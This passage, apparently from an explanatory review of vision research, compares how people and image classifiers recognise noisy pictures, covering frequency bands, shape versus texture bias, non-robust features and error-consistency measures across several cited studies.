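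This difference could matter a great deal with white noise. In a picture 224 pixels wide, about 15% of the noise power falls in the band people use, between 28 and 56 cycles, and about 80% is finer. White noise with σ = 0.10 therefore has σ ≈ 0.04 within that band and σ ≈ 0.09 above it. If the finer noise largely leaves people unaffected, the noise that does affect them is much weaker than the pixel values suggest. How much of the finer noise affects a given network depends on how far up the network's own band reaches.

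People use fairly fine detail, in a band from 28 to 56 cycles per image, where one light-dark cycle is only 4 to 8 pixels wide. Subramanian and colleagues describe the networks' band as centred on low frequencies. It is wider than the people's band, and part of the extra width is at the coarse end, where noise barely affected people. The results therefore don't support a simple division in which people use coarse detail and networks use fine detail.

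### Why the same band can't apply to CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 photographs are too small to contain detail as fine as 28 cycles per image, yet people recognise nearly all of them when no noise is added. So the band of spatial frequencies that people use must change with the picture.

*Letter identification is not scale invariant!* reports such a change in masking experiments with letters from 0.07 to 10 degrees of visual angle. The frequency that people rely on rose only as the 2/3 power of the fineness of the letter's strokes, not in direct proportion as the researchers had expected. If a letter shrinks to an eighth of its size, its strokes become eight times as fine, but the frequency rises only fourfold, so the number of cycles per letter halves. People therefore use coarser features, relative to the letter's size, when they read small letters, and the same could be true of small cars.

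People can also recognise some things from very coarse patterns when nothing else is available. Parish and Sperling (1991) describe earlier work in which letters became recognisable at 1 to 2 cycles per letter width, and faces were easiest to recognise around 4 cycles per face width. The only observer in that work was the researcher himself.

That work filtered the pictures instead of adding noise to them. Filtering shows which frequencies are enough for recognition, while masking with noise shows the frequencies at which noise interferes with it. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods give different results in people.

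### Later tests of the bands

The masking test has a weakness when it compares observers who differ in accuracy before any noise is added. Suppose one network gets 60% of the low-contrast pictures right and another gets 90%. The first needs to lose only 10 points to reach the 50% threshold, so weak noise in almost any band will be enough. Its band will look wide even if noise affects both networks in the same way.

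Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, raise this objection to the results for networks trained on optimised perturbations. These networks, which include the one with the widest band, do badly on low-contrast pictures. Gavrikov and Keuper measured each network's accuracy relative to its own score on low-contrast pictures without noise. They also used the whole ImageNet validation set and all 1,000 classes, which made the measurements more precise.

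They tested 48 networks with the same 50-layer design but different training. Neither the bands nor the other properties they measured predicted how well a network did across a wide range of unfamiliar pictures. They conclude that some earlier correlations probably arose because researchers had compared networks of different designs, or networks trained in only one way. They did not test people, so the one-octave result still rests on the original 14 participants.

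Wolff and colleagues looked for the filter that makes a network's errors most like people's. They compared a large vision transformer, trained on captioned pictures, with human answers from the Tübingen group's experiments. Blurring the test pictures slightly, with a blur 2.5 pixels wide, made the network more often fail on the same pictures that people got wrong. The best filter found by a computer search also kept mostly low frequencies. Blurring lowered the network's average accuracy across the benchmark's altered pictures from 78% to 72%, which is about the human average.

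Wolff and colleagues consider this consistent with Subramanian and colleagues' proposal to narrow the networks' band. But the two results point to different frequencies. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the best blur removes about 85% of the strength of a wave at 28 cycles and almost all of one at 56, so it removes most of the band that people seemed to need in the masking test.

Viewing time may explain the conflict. The Tübingen participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second, while Subramanian and colleagues' participants could look for as long as they wanted. Human vision is less sensitive to fine patterns in views as short as the Tübingen ones. Wolff and colleagues built a filter from earlier measurements of this sensitivity, and it matched people's errors about as well as the best blur. Running the masking test with both viewing times would show whether viewing time shifts the band.

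Subramanian and colleagues also suggested that a narrower band might make networks more robust. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested a related idea, using optimised perturbations instead of random noise. They studied networks trained to imitate activity recorded from people's brains, along with several comparison networks. The more a network relied on the band from 28 to 56 cycles, the better it resisted the perturbations (rank correlation 0.98).

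They then trained new networks to rely on that band. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they shifted all the waves outside the band by random amounts, which made those frequencies useless for recognition. The networks relied more on the band but became less robust, and those trained with more of the altered pictures did worse. Training networks to rely on low frequencies instead made them slightly more robust at best. The near-perfect correlation was therefore misleading about the cause. Shao and colleagues did not test random noise, so a narrower band might still help with ordinary grain.

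### Tracing one error to one band

A network that can use fine detail may still mislabel a particular noisy car for a reason unrelated to that ability. It might recognise cars entirely by their coarse outline and fail because rectification turns fine noise into a steady shift in its responses. A masking test would then show that the network is sensitive to high frequencies, even though it doesn't use them to recognise cars.

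The spectrum of a disturbance also omits much of what determines its effect on a classifier. Yin and colleagues created random noise with the same average power at each frequency as the fog in CIFAR-10-C, and trained a network on pictures with this noise. The network became more resistant to low-frequency waves but much worse at recognising objects in fog. In the thickest fog, it scored 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for a network with ordinary training. Fog has smooth banks and gradients, which the noise lacked.

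An experimenter who adds the noise knows exactly what it was, and so can test what caused a single error. For each noisy car that a network labels "frog", the experimenter could remove only the noise above 8 cycles per image and see whether the label returns to "automobile". This also removes about 80% of the noise power, and any large reduction might have the same effect. A fair comparison would therefore keep the noise at all frequencies but scale its amplitude to about 0.44 times the original, so that the total power matches. If removing the fine noise corrects many more labels than weakening all of it, the fine noise caused those errors. The same test on cars labelled "truck" would show whether the two mistakes come from different parts of the noise.

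## Do people rely on shape and classifiers on texture?

A popular explanation of the noisy car concerns the kind of feature that people and classifiers use:

1. People recognise a car mainly by its overall form.
2. Classifiers depend more on local surface patterns, such as fur, bark or painted metal.
3. Random noise spoils surface patterns before it spoils the form.
4. So a person still sees a car when the classifier has already changed its answer.

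Researchers have tested the claims about people and classifiers many times. They have studied the claim about noise much less, although the explanation depends on it just as much.

Shape and texture don't always correspond to coarse and fine detail. A car's shape includes the edge of its roof, which may be one pixel wide, while a zebra's stripes are texture and can be broad.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

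The best-known evidence comes from pictures in which shape and texture belong to different classes. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) combined 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds with 48 photographs of textures to make 1,280 new pictures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The pictures were made with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. The sixteen categories included car, truck and bird, but not frog.

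Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and clicked on a category. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers then took the answers that matched either the shape or the texture and calculated the proportion that matched the shape:

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
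| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Another ten people still showed a substantial bias towards shape even when the researchers told them to ignore the shapes and name the textures.

A network doesn't need to learn much about overall form to classify most ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that can only examine patches of 9 by 9 pixels and can't use how the patches fit together. Its top five answers included the correct label for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for a normal ResNet-50. If small patches are enough for most of the training pictures, a network can do well in training without learning the outline of a car.

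### Training on repainted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting so that texture would not help identify the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape share of 81%, compared with 22% when trained on the original photographs. They also tested it on noise that was not in its training data.

The last two columns of the table show errors as a percentage of AlexNet's, so lower is better. The final column averages over fifteen kinds of corruption, three of which are noise.

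| Training pictures | Accuracy on clean ImageNet | Error with Gaussian noise | Average error, all corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 79.8 | 76.7 |
| Repainted | 60.2% | 71.2 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 66.2 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.7% | 75.9 | 73.8 |

Training on repainted pictures clearly helped networks classify noisy images. But the network that trained only on them did slightly worse than the ordinary one on average, because it made more errors on most blurred pictures and on brightened ones. The best network under noise had trained on both repainted and ordinary pictures, so half of its training pictures still had useful textures. Further training on ordinary photographs then undid about 70% of the improvement under noise.

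These results fit the idea that relying on shape protects a network from noise. They also fit the simpler explanation that any training on a wide variety of strange pictures makes a network more robust.

### Does noise spoil texture first?

Geirhos and colleagues write in their discussion that noise easily distorts textures while shape stays relatively stable. They didn't measure this separately, but a small calculation suggests it is often true.

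Averaging keeps the outline of a car detectable despite the noise, as in the patch comparison in the first section. If the roof is 0.3 darker than the sky and the noise in each pixel has σ = 0.05, averaging ten pixels on each side of the edge gives a difference more than thirteen times as large as the remaining noise.

Texture is more exposed because it consists largely of variation from pixel to pixel, and noise adds variation of its own. If the brightness of a smooth car door varies with a standard deviation of 0.01, the noisy door has

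√(0.01² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.051.

The door now looks about five times as rough. Measuring over a larger area gives a more precise estimate of 0.051, but doesn't recover the original 0.01. So noise can hide a car's texture, and it can also make a smooth surface resemble a rough one. A strong texture, such as black and white stripes, would still be clear under the same noise.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* measured how much texture and edge detail CIFAR-10 pictures lost under optimised perturbations. As the perturbations grew, the texture's similarity to the original fell to zero, but some edges survived. At all but the weakest perturbations, a vision transformer kept 8 to 11 percentage points less of its clean accuracy than a second convolutional network did. Vision transformers are supposed to depend more on shape, so this result suggests that relying on shape isn't enough to read these pictures.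 People couldn't read the more heavily altered pictures either, so an object can be unrecognisable even when some of its edges survive.

### Problems with the mixed pictures

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise several objections to the experiment with mixed pictures. Style transfer copies colours and pieces of outline along with the texture. It also spreads the texture over the background, so the picture contains more texture than shape. People answered by clicking on icons of object silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to look for shapes.

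The copied outlines matter especially for cars. Geirhos and colleagues had trouble finding a surface pattern for many manufactured objects, so they used photographs of many objects of the same kind side by side. A "bottle texture", for example, shows rows of bottles. A network that outputs "bottle" may have recognised the shape of a small bottle, but the scoring counts this as a texture response.

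The shape share also does not show how often a network recognises neither object. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give the example of one network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right and another that gets 80% and 20%. Both have a shape share of 80%. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, the networks named the shape in 4% of the mixed pictures and the texture in 21%. About three quarters of their answers matched neither.

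People also had trouble identifying the textures. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures, and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the original mixed pictures, agreement was 0.73 on the shapes but only 0.29 on the textures. People may therefore have chosen shapes partly because they couldn't tell what the textures were.

People and networks still differ, since they responded very differently to the same flawed pictures. But because of these flaws, a shape share of 22% doesn't show that a network uses texture for 78% of its decisions on ordinary photographs.

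### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of using mixed pictures, and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted the overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also disrupted local shape, since each piece was only about 37 pixels wide, roughly enough for one wheel of a car that fills the picture. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale.

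Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, and the answer buttons showed the names of the sixteen categories instead of silhouettes. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the same observer's accuracy on the original pictures.

| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
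| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50's performance dropped most under the 6 by 6 shuffle, which leaves the texture inside each piece intact. A network that recognised objects from texture alone should have still performed well. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning small parts and pieces of contour, and aren't inherently biased towards texture.

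The smoothing result supports that conclusion less than it may seem to. After smoothing, the basic network lost 20.5% of its accuracy and people lost only 2.1%, so the network still depended far more on fine surface detail than people did. The test may understate the network's dependence, because a nearly identical filter left about half of the texture in place by the researchers' own measure. As a side effect, shuffling creates straight edges between pieces that don't belong together.

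The human results also weaken the claim that people need the overall form. Shuffling nine large pieces of an image barely affected people's recognition, and they still recognised about three quarters as many objects after the 6 by 6 shuffle. People seem able to use whichever cue is left. This ability would also help them read noisy images, but it is a different explanation from a fixed preference for shape.

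Burgert and colleagues didn't test noise. If their account is right, speckle could harm a basic network mainly by breaking up the edges of wheels and windows, rather than by changing texture.

### What the training pictures encourage

Convolutional networks easily learn shapes when the task requires it. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained two such networks on large letters made of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

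Hermann and colleagues trace much of the preference for texture to how researchers prepare ImageNet photographs for training. They usually cut a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes only 8% of its area, and enlarge it. A piece that small may show part of a car door but not the car's outline. Using the centre of each photograph instead raised the shape share of a ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 28.4%.

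The researchers also tried six changes to the appearance of half of the training pictures, each separately. Gaussian noise raised the shape share most, from 19.5% to 30.7%. The network named the texture less often (38.8% of pictures instead of 48.4%) and the shape more often (17.2% instead of 11.7%). This indirectly supports the claim that noise makes texture unreliable, since a network trained on noisy pictures learns to use texture less.

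With colour changes, blur, noise, larger pieces and longer training combined, the shape share reached 62.2%. Accuracy on clean photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%, so ignoring texture lowers accuracy when texture is informative.

It's unclear how much of this applies to CIFAR-10. Researchers training networks on those small photographs usually shift them by a few pixels and don't enlarge small pieces, so the networks see nearly the whole object each time. Ho-Phuoc's two networks had trained on photographs with patches cut out, but in Hermann and colleagues' ImageNet tests that method raised the shape share by only about two percentage points.

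### More shape without more robustness

If a preference for texture causes errors under noise, networks with higher shape shares should be more accurate on noisy images. Three of the networks in the first table were also included in the Tübingen noise test, and they ranked in the opposite order. At a noise width of 0.10, VGG-16, which chose shapes least often, was the most accurate, and AlexNet, which chose them most often, was the least accurate. However, this comparison covers only three networks, and AlexNet was also the least accurate on clean pictures. A fair test would keep the network design the same and change only the training.

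In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) did this with an 18-layer residual network and twenty ImageNet classes. They converted photographs to edge maps, which are line drawings with no surface texture. They also repainted the photographs and the edge maps, and in one version blended a repainted edge map with the original photograph. One network trained only on ordinary photographs, while the others started with the pictures in the first column and then trained on ordinary photographs as well.

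| Training pictures | Shape answers (of 100) | Texture answers (of 100) | Average accuracy, all corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

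Training on edge maps made the network choose shapes four times as often without making it more robust on average. The most robust network chose shapes much less often than the others trained on altered pictures. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes networks more robust and that the increased use of shape is a by-product.

Their average covers fifteen corruptions, but the noisy car involves only noise. On speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter areas, the network trained on edge maps scored 67.8% and the ordinary one 61.3%. The edge-trained network did worse than the ordinary one on pictures covered in frost and on pictures with enlarged pixels. So learning edges may give some protection against noise, even if it doesn't make networks more robust in general.

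Another result suggests that the ordinary network had already learned features that work on noisy images. Mummadi and colleagues retrained only the scales and offsets in its normalisation layers on pictures with speckle noise, leaving its filters unchanged. Its accuracy rose from 61.3% to 82.7%, slightly above the 80.2% that the edge-map network reached after the same retraining. The researchers infer that ordinary training gives these features too little weight.

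### Shape in newer models

The modern ResNet-50 in Burgert and colleagues' table has the same basic design as the old one, but it kept more than twice as much accuracy after the 6 by 6 shuffle. The vision transformer did about as well as the modern ResNet-50, so replacing convolution with attention isn't necessary for this improvement, and it isn't sufficient for human-like results.

CLIP, a vision-language model trained to match pictures with captions, came closest to people. The version tested uses a vision transformer to process the pictures. Burgert and colleagues suggest that captions direct training towards what a picture shows and away from surface detail. But CLIP's training pictures also differed in number and kind, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the captions. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a similar shift on pictures whose shape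 and texture conflict. Standard networks mostly classified these pictures by texture, while networks trained with guidance from language did so by shape more often.

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined an earlier step in vision, separating an object from its background. The researchers tested whether they could read this separation from the internal responses of several transformers. In most of the models, they could do so even when the textures were random, so these responses must contain information about shape. The paper leaves open whether the models also use texture and whether they separate objects from backgrounds as people do.

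These results make the slogan "networks see texture" out of date for many current models. They don't show that using shape helps those models with noise, because none of the experiments added noise.

### Patterns that people don't notice

A classifier can also rely on patterns that don't look like either shape or texture to a person. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any number f(x) that one can calculate from a picture x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and features scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if

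average of y · f(x) > 0,

so that it tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is robust if this remains true after somebody makes the most damaging small change allowed to each picture. Ordinary training rewards a feature for being useful, whether or not it is robust or visible to people.

Ilyas and colleagues mislabelled CIFAR-10 to find out whether useful but fragile features exist. They picked a random target class for each training photograph, computed a small perturbation that made a network choose that class, and changed the label to match. A photograph labelled "frog" might still look like a car. They trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally.

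The new network could only have learned this from the perturbations, unless the perturbations had also slightly altered the visible features. A stricter version of the experiment rules that out. The researchers gave every photograph of one class the same wrong label, so every car might be labelled "frog". A network that learned the visible features would then label real cars "frog" and score badly. The network trained on these labels still got 43.7% right, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that really do go with each class in CIFAR-10.

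On this view, a classifier that mislabels a car as a frog can be responding to a real pattern that helps identify frogs in clean photographs.

Applying this to random noise takes care, because a feature, like a classifier's answer, can withstand noise and still fail under a smaller computed change. Suppose a faint pattern raises or lowers each of the 3,072 values in a picture by 0.005. A filter that matches the whole pattern, scaled to have length 1, responds with 0.005 × √3072 ≈ 0.28. Noise with σ = 0.05 changes that response by only about 0.05, but a computed change of 0.01 per value reverses it. If the pattern covers only a 3 by 3 patch (27 colour values), the response is about 0.026, which is smaller than the noise's effect. So unnoticed features can explain errors under random noise only if they cover a small enough area, or if the noise shifts them systematically.

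People may be partly sensitive to such patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to deceptive pictures, and did much better than chance on most of them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of the fragile features are small patterns that mean nothing by themselves but are associated with visible ones. A few bright pixels that usually appear beside a car's window might be one such pattern.

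Other errors may not reflect any predictive pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of trained weights. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that such errors exist. A blind spot should mislead only one network, while a pattern that really predicts "frog" should mislead many separately trained networks.

### Truck, frog and bird under each account

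If people rely on shape, then when they misidentify a noisy car, they should mostly call it a truck and hardly ever a frog. A classifier's mistakes should depend on which features it uses.

| Features used | "Truck" | "Frog" or "bird" |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | Likely even without noise, since both vehicles have metal, glass and rubber surfaces | More likely as grain makes smooth bodywork look rough |
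| Local shape | Likely, since both have wheels, windows and lights | Likely only if noise hides these parts or creates misleading edges |
| Unnoticed patterns | Likely if photographs of cars and trucks share them | Possible if noise hides the car's patterns or imitates another class's |

Mislabeling a car as "truck" is therefore weak evidence about what went wrong, because every account allows for it. "Frog" is more informative, because the texture account explains most directly why a class that the classifier predicts too often can have a very different shape from a car.

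Mummadi and colleagues' networks would be well suited to testing this, since their twenty classes include sports car, trolley bus, tailed frog and albatross. The test would count the wrong labels each network gives to noisy sports cars. If classifiers respond to speckle as they do to texture, the network trained on ordinary photographs should label the cars "tailed frog" or "albatross" more often than the one trained on edge maps. Both networks should still label some of the cars "trolley bus".

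## Do people and classifiers fail on the same images?

A person and a classifier can have the same accuracy and still fail on different images. Suppose each labels 90 of 100 noisy images correctly. If both mislabel the same ten, they may be missing the same features. If they have no errors in common, they probably rely on different information.

Observers that use the same strategy should make similar errors, but similar errors don't prove that they use the same strategy. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two programs that sort a list in different ways but always produce the same result.

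### Allowing for chance

Dodge and Karam had already reported little correlation between the errors of people and networks on distorted photographs of dogs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann adapted a measure that psychologists use to compare two raters, and called it error consistency, or κ. For each picture, it records only whether each observer was right or wrong. The observed agreement is the share of pictures that both got right or both got wrong. Some agreement will happen by chance, and for observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ whose errors are independent it is

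expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency is the agreement beyond that, as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both observers fail on exactly the same pictures. A negative value means they tend to fail on different pictures.

If a person is right 90% of the time and a network 60% of the time, their expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. If they actually agree on 60% of the pictures, κ is 0.02 / 0.42, or about 0.05. The table shows this example for 1,000 pictures.

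| | Independent errors | Observed agreement of 0.60 | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 540 | 550 | 600 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 50 | 100 |
| Only the person right | 360 | 350 | 300 |
| Only the network right | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| κ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

In the last column, the network fails on every picture that the person gets wrong, but it also makes 300 other errors. The agreement therefore can't exceed 1 − |p₁ − p₂| = 0.70, and κ can't exceed 0.12 / 0.42, or about 0.29. Observers with very different accuracies always have a low κ.

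These accuracies are close to those of the person and the wide network in Ho-Phuoc's study on CIFAR-10 photographs with noise of σ = 0.05. Whether κ is 0 or 0.29, the person is right and the network is wrong on at least 30% of the pictures. The accuracies largely determine how common such pictures are, and κ has little effect. κ is more useful for finding out whether the few pictures that people misread are also hard for networks.

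It also doesn't account for which wrong label each observer chose. If a person labels a noisy image of a car as a truck and a network labels it as a frog, they count as agreeing because both are wrong.

### Networks agree with one another

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann reused ten people's answers from the experiments on shape and texture. Each person had judged the 1,280 mixed pictures, 160 line drawings and 160 black silhouettes. The researchers gave the same pictures to sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

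They also tested CORnet-S, a network that passes signals through some of its layers repeatedly. Its designers had called it the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. On the mixed pictures, the results included:

| Observers compared | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people (average) | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
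| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S made nearly the same errors as an ordinary ResNet-50, and its errors were no more like people's than those of the much older AlexNet. The highest κ in the study was 0.793, between ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, whose layers are connected differently. κ between people and networks was close to zero on line drawings too. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann conclude that networks are remarkably consistent with one another, whatever their design, and that people and networks very likely use different strategies.

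The near-zero values are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they look, because people were far more accurate than the networks. From the paper's average accuracies, we can calculate the highest κ a typical person and a typical network could have reached.

| Pictures | People right | Networks right | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed shape and texture | 78% | 18% | 0.12 |
| Line drawings | 87% | 23% | 0.08 |
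| Silhouettes | 75% | 45% | 0.42 |

ResNet-50's κ of 0.068 on the mixed pictures is therefore more than half the maximum its accuracy allowed. On line drawings, the networks' accuracy was so low that a κ near zero was almost unavoidable. That low accuracy is itself a big difference from people, but κ was meant to measure something accuracy doesn't. κ could be higher on the silhouettes, where the more accurate networks did make errors more like people's.

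The same problem affects a result that seems to be evidence that shape matters. One network trained on repainted photographs chose shapes 81% of the time on the mixed pictures, and its κ with people was 0.195. Because the scoring counts only the shape as correct, choosing shapes more often also raises a network's accuracy, and with it the highest κ it can reach.

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) makes a similar objection and attributes the low κ between people and networks at least partly to their different accuracies. It also questions the very high values between networks, which it traces to biases in the step that turns internal responses into labels. On a dataset of neural recordings from monkeys, κ averaged 0.23 between networks, about the same as the 0.22 between the monkeys.

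Over-predicting a class can cause such a bias. Suppose two networks label every noisy CIFAR-10 picture "frog". Both are right on all the frogs and wrong on everything else, so their κ is 1 even though neither has recognised anything. If one network always answers "bird" instead, the two are never right on the same picture and κ is about −0.11. A high κ between networks under heavy noise may therefore mean only that they favour the same class.

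### More training pictures

The earlier Tübingen noise experiment can't be used to calculate κ, because different people saw different pictures. Geirhos and colleagues therefore showed several people the same pictures for *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, their 2021 comparison with newer models. They calculated κ separately for each type and strength of distortion and averaged the results. Their seventeen sets of pictures included uniform noise, blur, sketches and silhouettes.

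In a test of 52 models, people and models still made different errors, although the best models were by then more accurate than people on most image sets. Most models, including those trained in very different ways, still shared errors with one another. Models trained on ten to a thousand times as many images often made errors more like people's.

The research group has since added larger models to its public results. The figures in the table come from ecosyste.ms' *modelvshuman* page, which copies the project's description. ViT-L and ViT-22B are vision transformers. The accuracies are averages over the altered pictures.

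| Model | Training pictures | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ViT-L | 1 million | 70.6% | 0.222 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| ViT-22B | 4 billion | 79.8% | 0.258 |

ViT-L, trained on 14 million pictures, was over 17 points more accurate than ResNet-50, but its κ with people was almost the same. CLIP had a higher κ than the version of ViT-22B in the table, even though it was less accurate and trained on a tenth as many pictures. CLIP learned from captions, so the number of pictures isn't the only thing that matters. These averages combine the noise set with sixteen others, so they don't show how similar any model's errors are to people's on noisy pictures.

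### How reliable is κ?

Many of the differences in that table may be due to chance. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, point out that researchers had often reported κ without a margin of error. To estimate one, they resampled the pictures in an experiment thousands of times, allowing repeats, and recalculated κ each time. In simulations with 400 pictures, the 95% range for κ was still about 0.2 wide. That is about as large as the difference between people and models in the 2021 data, where each type and strength of distortion had only 160 to 640 pictures.

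Averaging over many distortions makes the final figures more precise. When Klein and colleagues repeated the full calculation for the 2021 data, people were still more consistent with one another than any model was with people. But no model's range was clearly separate from the next model's in the ranking. The overall ranking was fairly stable, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.88 between the original and the resampled versions. Klein and colleagues take this to mean that 88% of pairs of models stayed in the same order, but their own definition of τ subtracts the share of reversed pairs, so the correct figure is 94%.

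They also give κ a more intuitive meaning. Suppose two observers are equally accurate, and the second copies the first's result, right or wrong, on a share c of the pictures and answers independently on the rest. The observed agreement is then

c + (1 − c) × expected agreement,

and putting this into the formula gives κ = c. A κ of 0.3 is what we would see if one observer copied 30% of the other's results. With unequal accuracies this no longer holds in general, but it does if the person being copied is right exactly half the time.

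Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 pictures per observer, with accuracies near 75% and no higher than 90%. If either observer makes no errors, κ is 0.

This advice is hard to follow here because the question is about pictures that people can still read, such as the noisy car, and people make few errors on them to compare. The person in Ho-Phuoc's study was wrong on only 99 of 1,000 noisy photographs. Adding noise until people score 75% would produce more errors, but it would also add pictures in which they can no longer see the car.

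### Comparing distortions by how hard they are for people

A blur of 5 pixels and a noise width of 0.10 have no common unit, so averaging over distortions can mix easy pictures with nearly impossible ones. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) put distortions on one scale by measuring how much each lowers human accuracy. They used fourteen of the distortion sets from the 2021 benchmark, including uniform noise, with four people for each type and strength of distortion.

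They first convert each accuracy a to ln(a / (1 − a)), which stretches out differences near 100%. The score for a distortion is then

Δ = (average for distorted pictures − average for undistorted pictures) / (standard deviation for undistorted pictures).

Human accuracy on undistorted pictures averaged 2.14 in log-odds, or about 89% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion's score is the number of standard deviations by which it moves human accuracy from that average. A distortion that lowers accuracy to 75% scores about −3.7, and one that lowers it to 50% scores about −7.6, whether it is noise, blur or anything else.

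The pictures fell into four groups by score: about as easy as the originals, moderately hard, very hard, and so hard that people did no better than chance. Xu and colleagues left out the last group when comparing models with people, because people could not recognize the pictures in it. That group includes the pictures with the strongest uniform noise, which had a width of 0.90.

Besides κ, they measured misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers chose the same wrong label for the pictures both got wrong. Like κ, it is corrected for chance. This measure is closer to the question of the noisy car because it distinguishes two observers who both answer "truck" from two who answer "truck" and "frog".

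Xu and colleagues tested 31 models and divided their average agreement with people by the agreement between people:

- On moderately hard pictures, vision-language models and convolutional networks made errors more like people's than vision transformers did.
- On very hard pictures, vision-language models and vision transformers were about equally close to people, and convolutional networks were further away.

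With moderate uniform noise, convolutional networks tended to fail on the same pictures as people and to choose the same wrong labels, while transformers did so less. When the noise was severe, the κ between convolutional networks and people was close to zero.

Moderate noise also led people to make the same mistakes as one another. The κ between people was similar for blur and noise, but two people who both misread a picture chose the same wrong label much more consistently when it was noisy than when it was blurred. Xu and colleagues suggest that mild distortions can mislead several observers toward the same wrong answer. For example, a noisy van might look like a truck to almost everyone. If some of these distortions mislead convolutional networks in the same way, some of the networks' errors under moderate noise may resemble people's.

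The change under severe noise is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues matched the distortions by human accuracy, but the models' accuracy could still differ between distortions. In the 2017 Tübingen test, people scored 75% and AlexNet 19% at a noise width of 0.10. At those accuracies, κ can't exceed about 0.15. Convolutional networks could therefore have a κ near zero mainly because noise made them so inaccurate.

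The comparison between model families also doesn't separate the effects of design and training. The vision-language models learned from captions and from much larger collections of pictures. Xu and colleagues count EfficientNet, a convolutional network, among the transformers. Still, overall, no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

### A fairer test on silhouettes

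Some of the newest models do reach that level in one test, though its images contain no noise. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 of the silhouettes from the 2020 comparison and used the same ten people's answers. They had adjusted ResNet-50's final step to silhouettes using the other 80 pictures, which brought its accuracy close to people's. This largely removes the objection about unequal accuracies.

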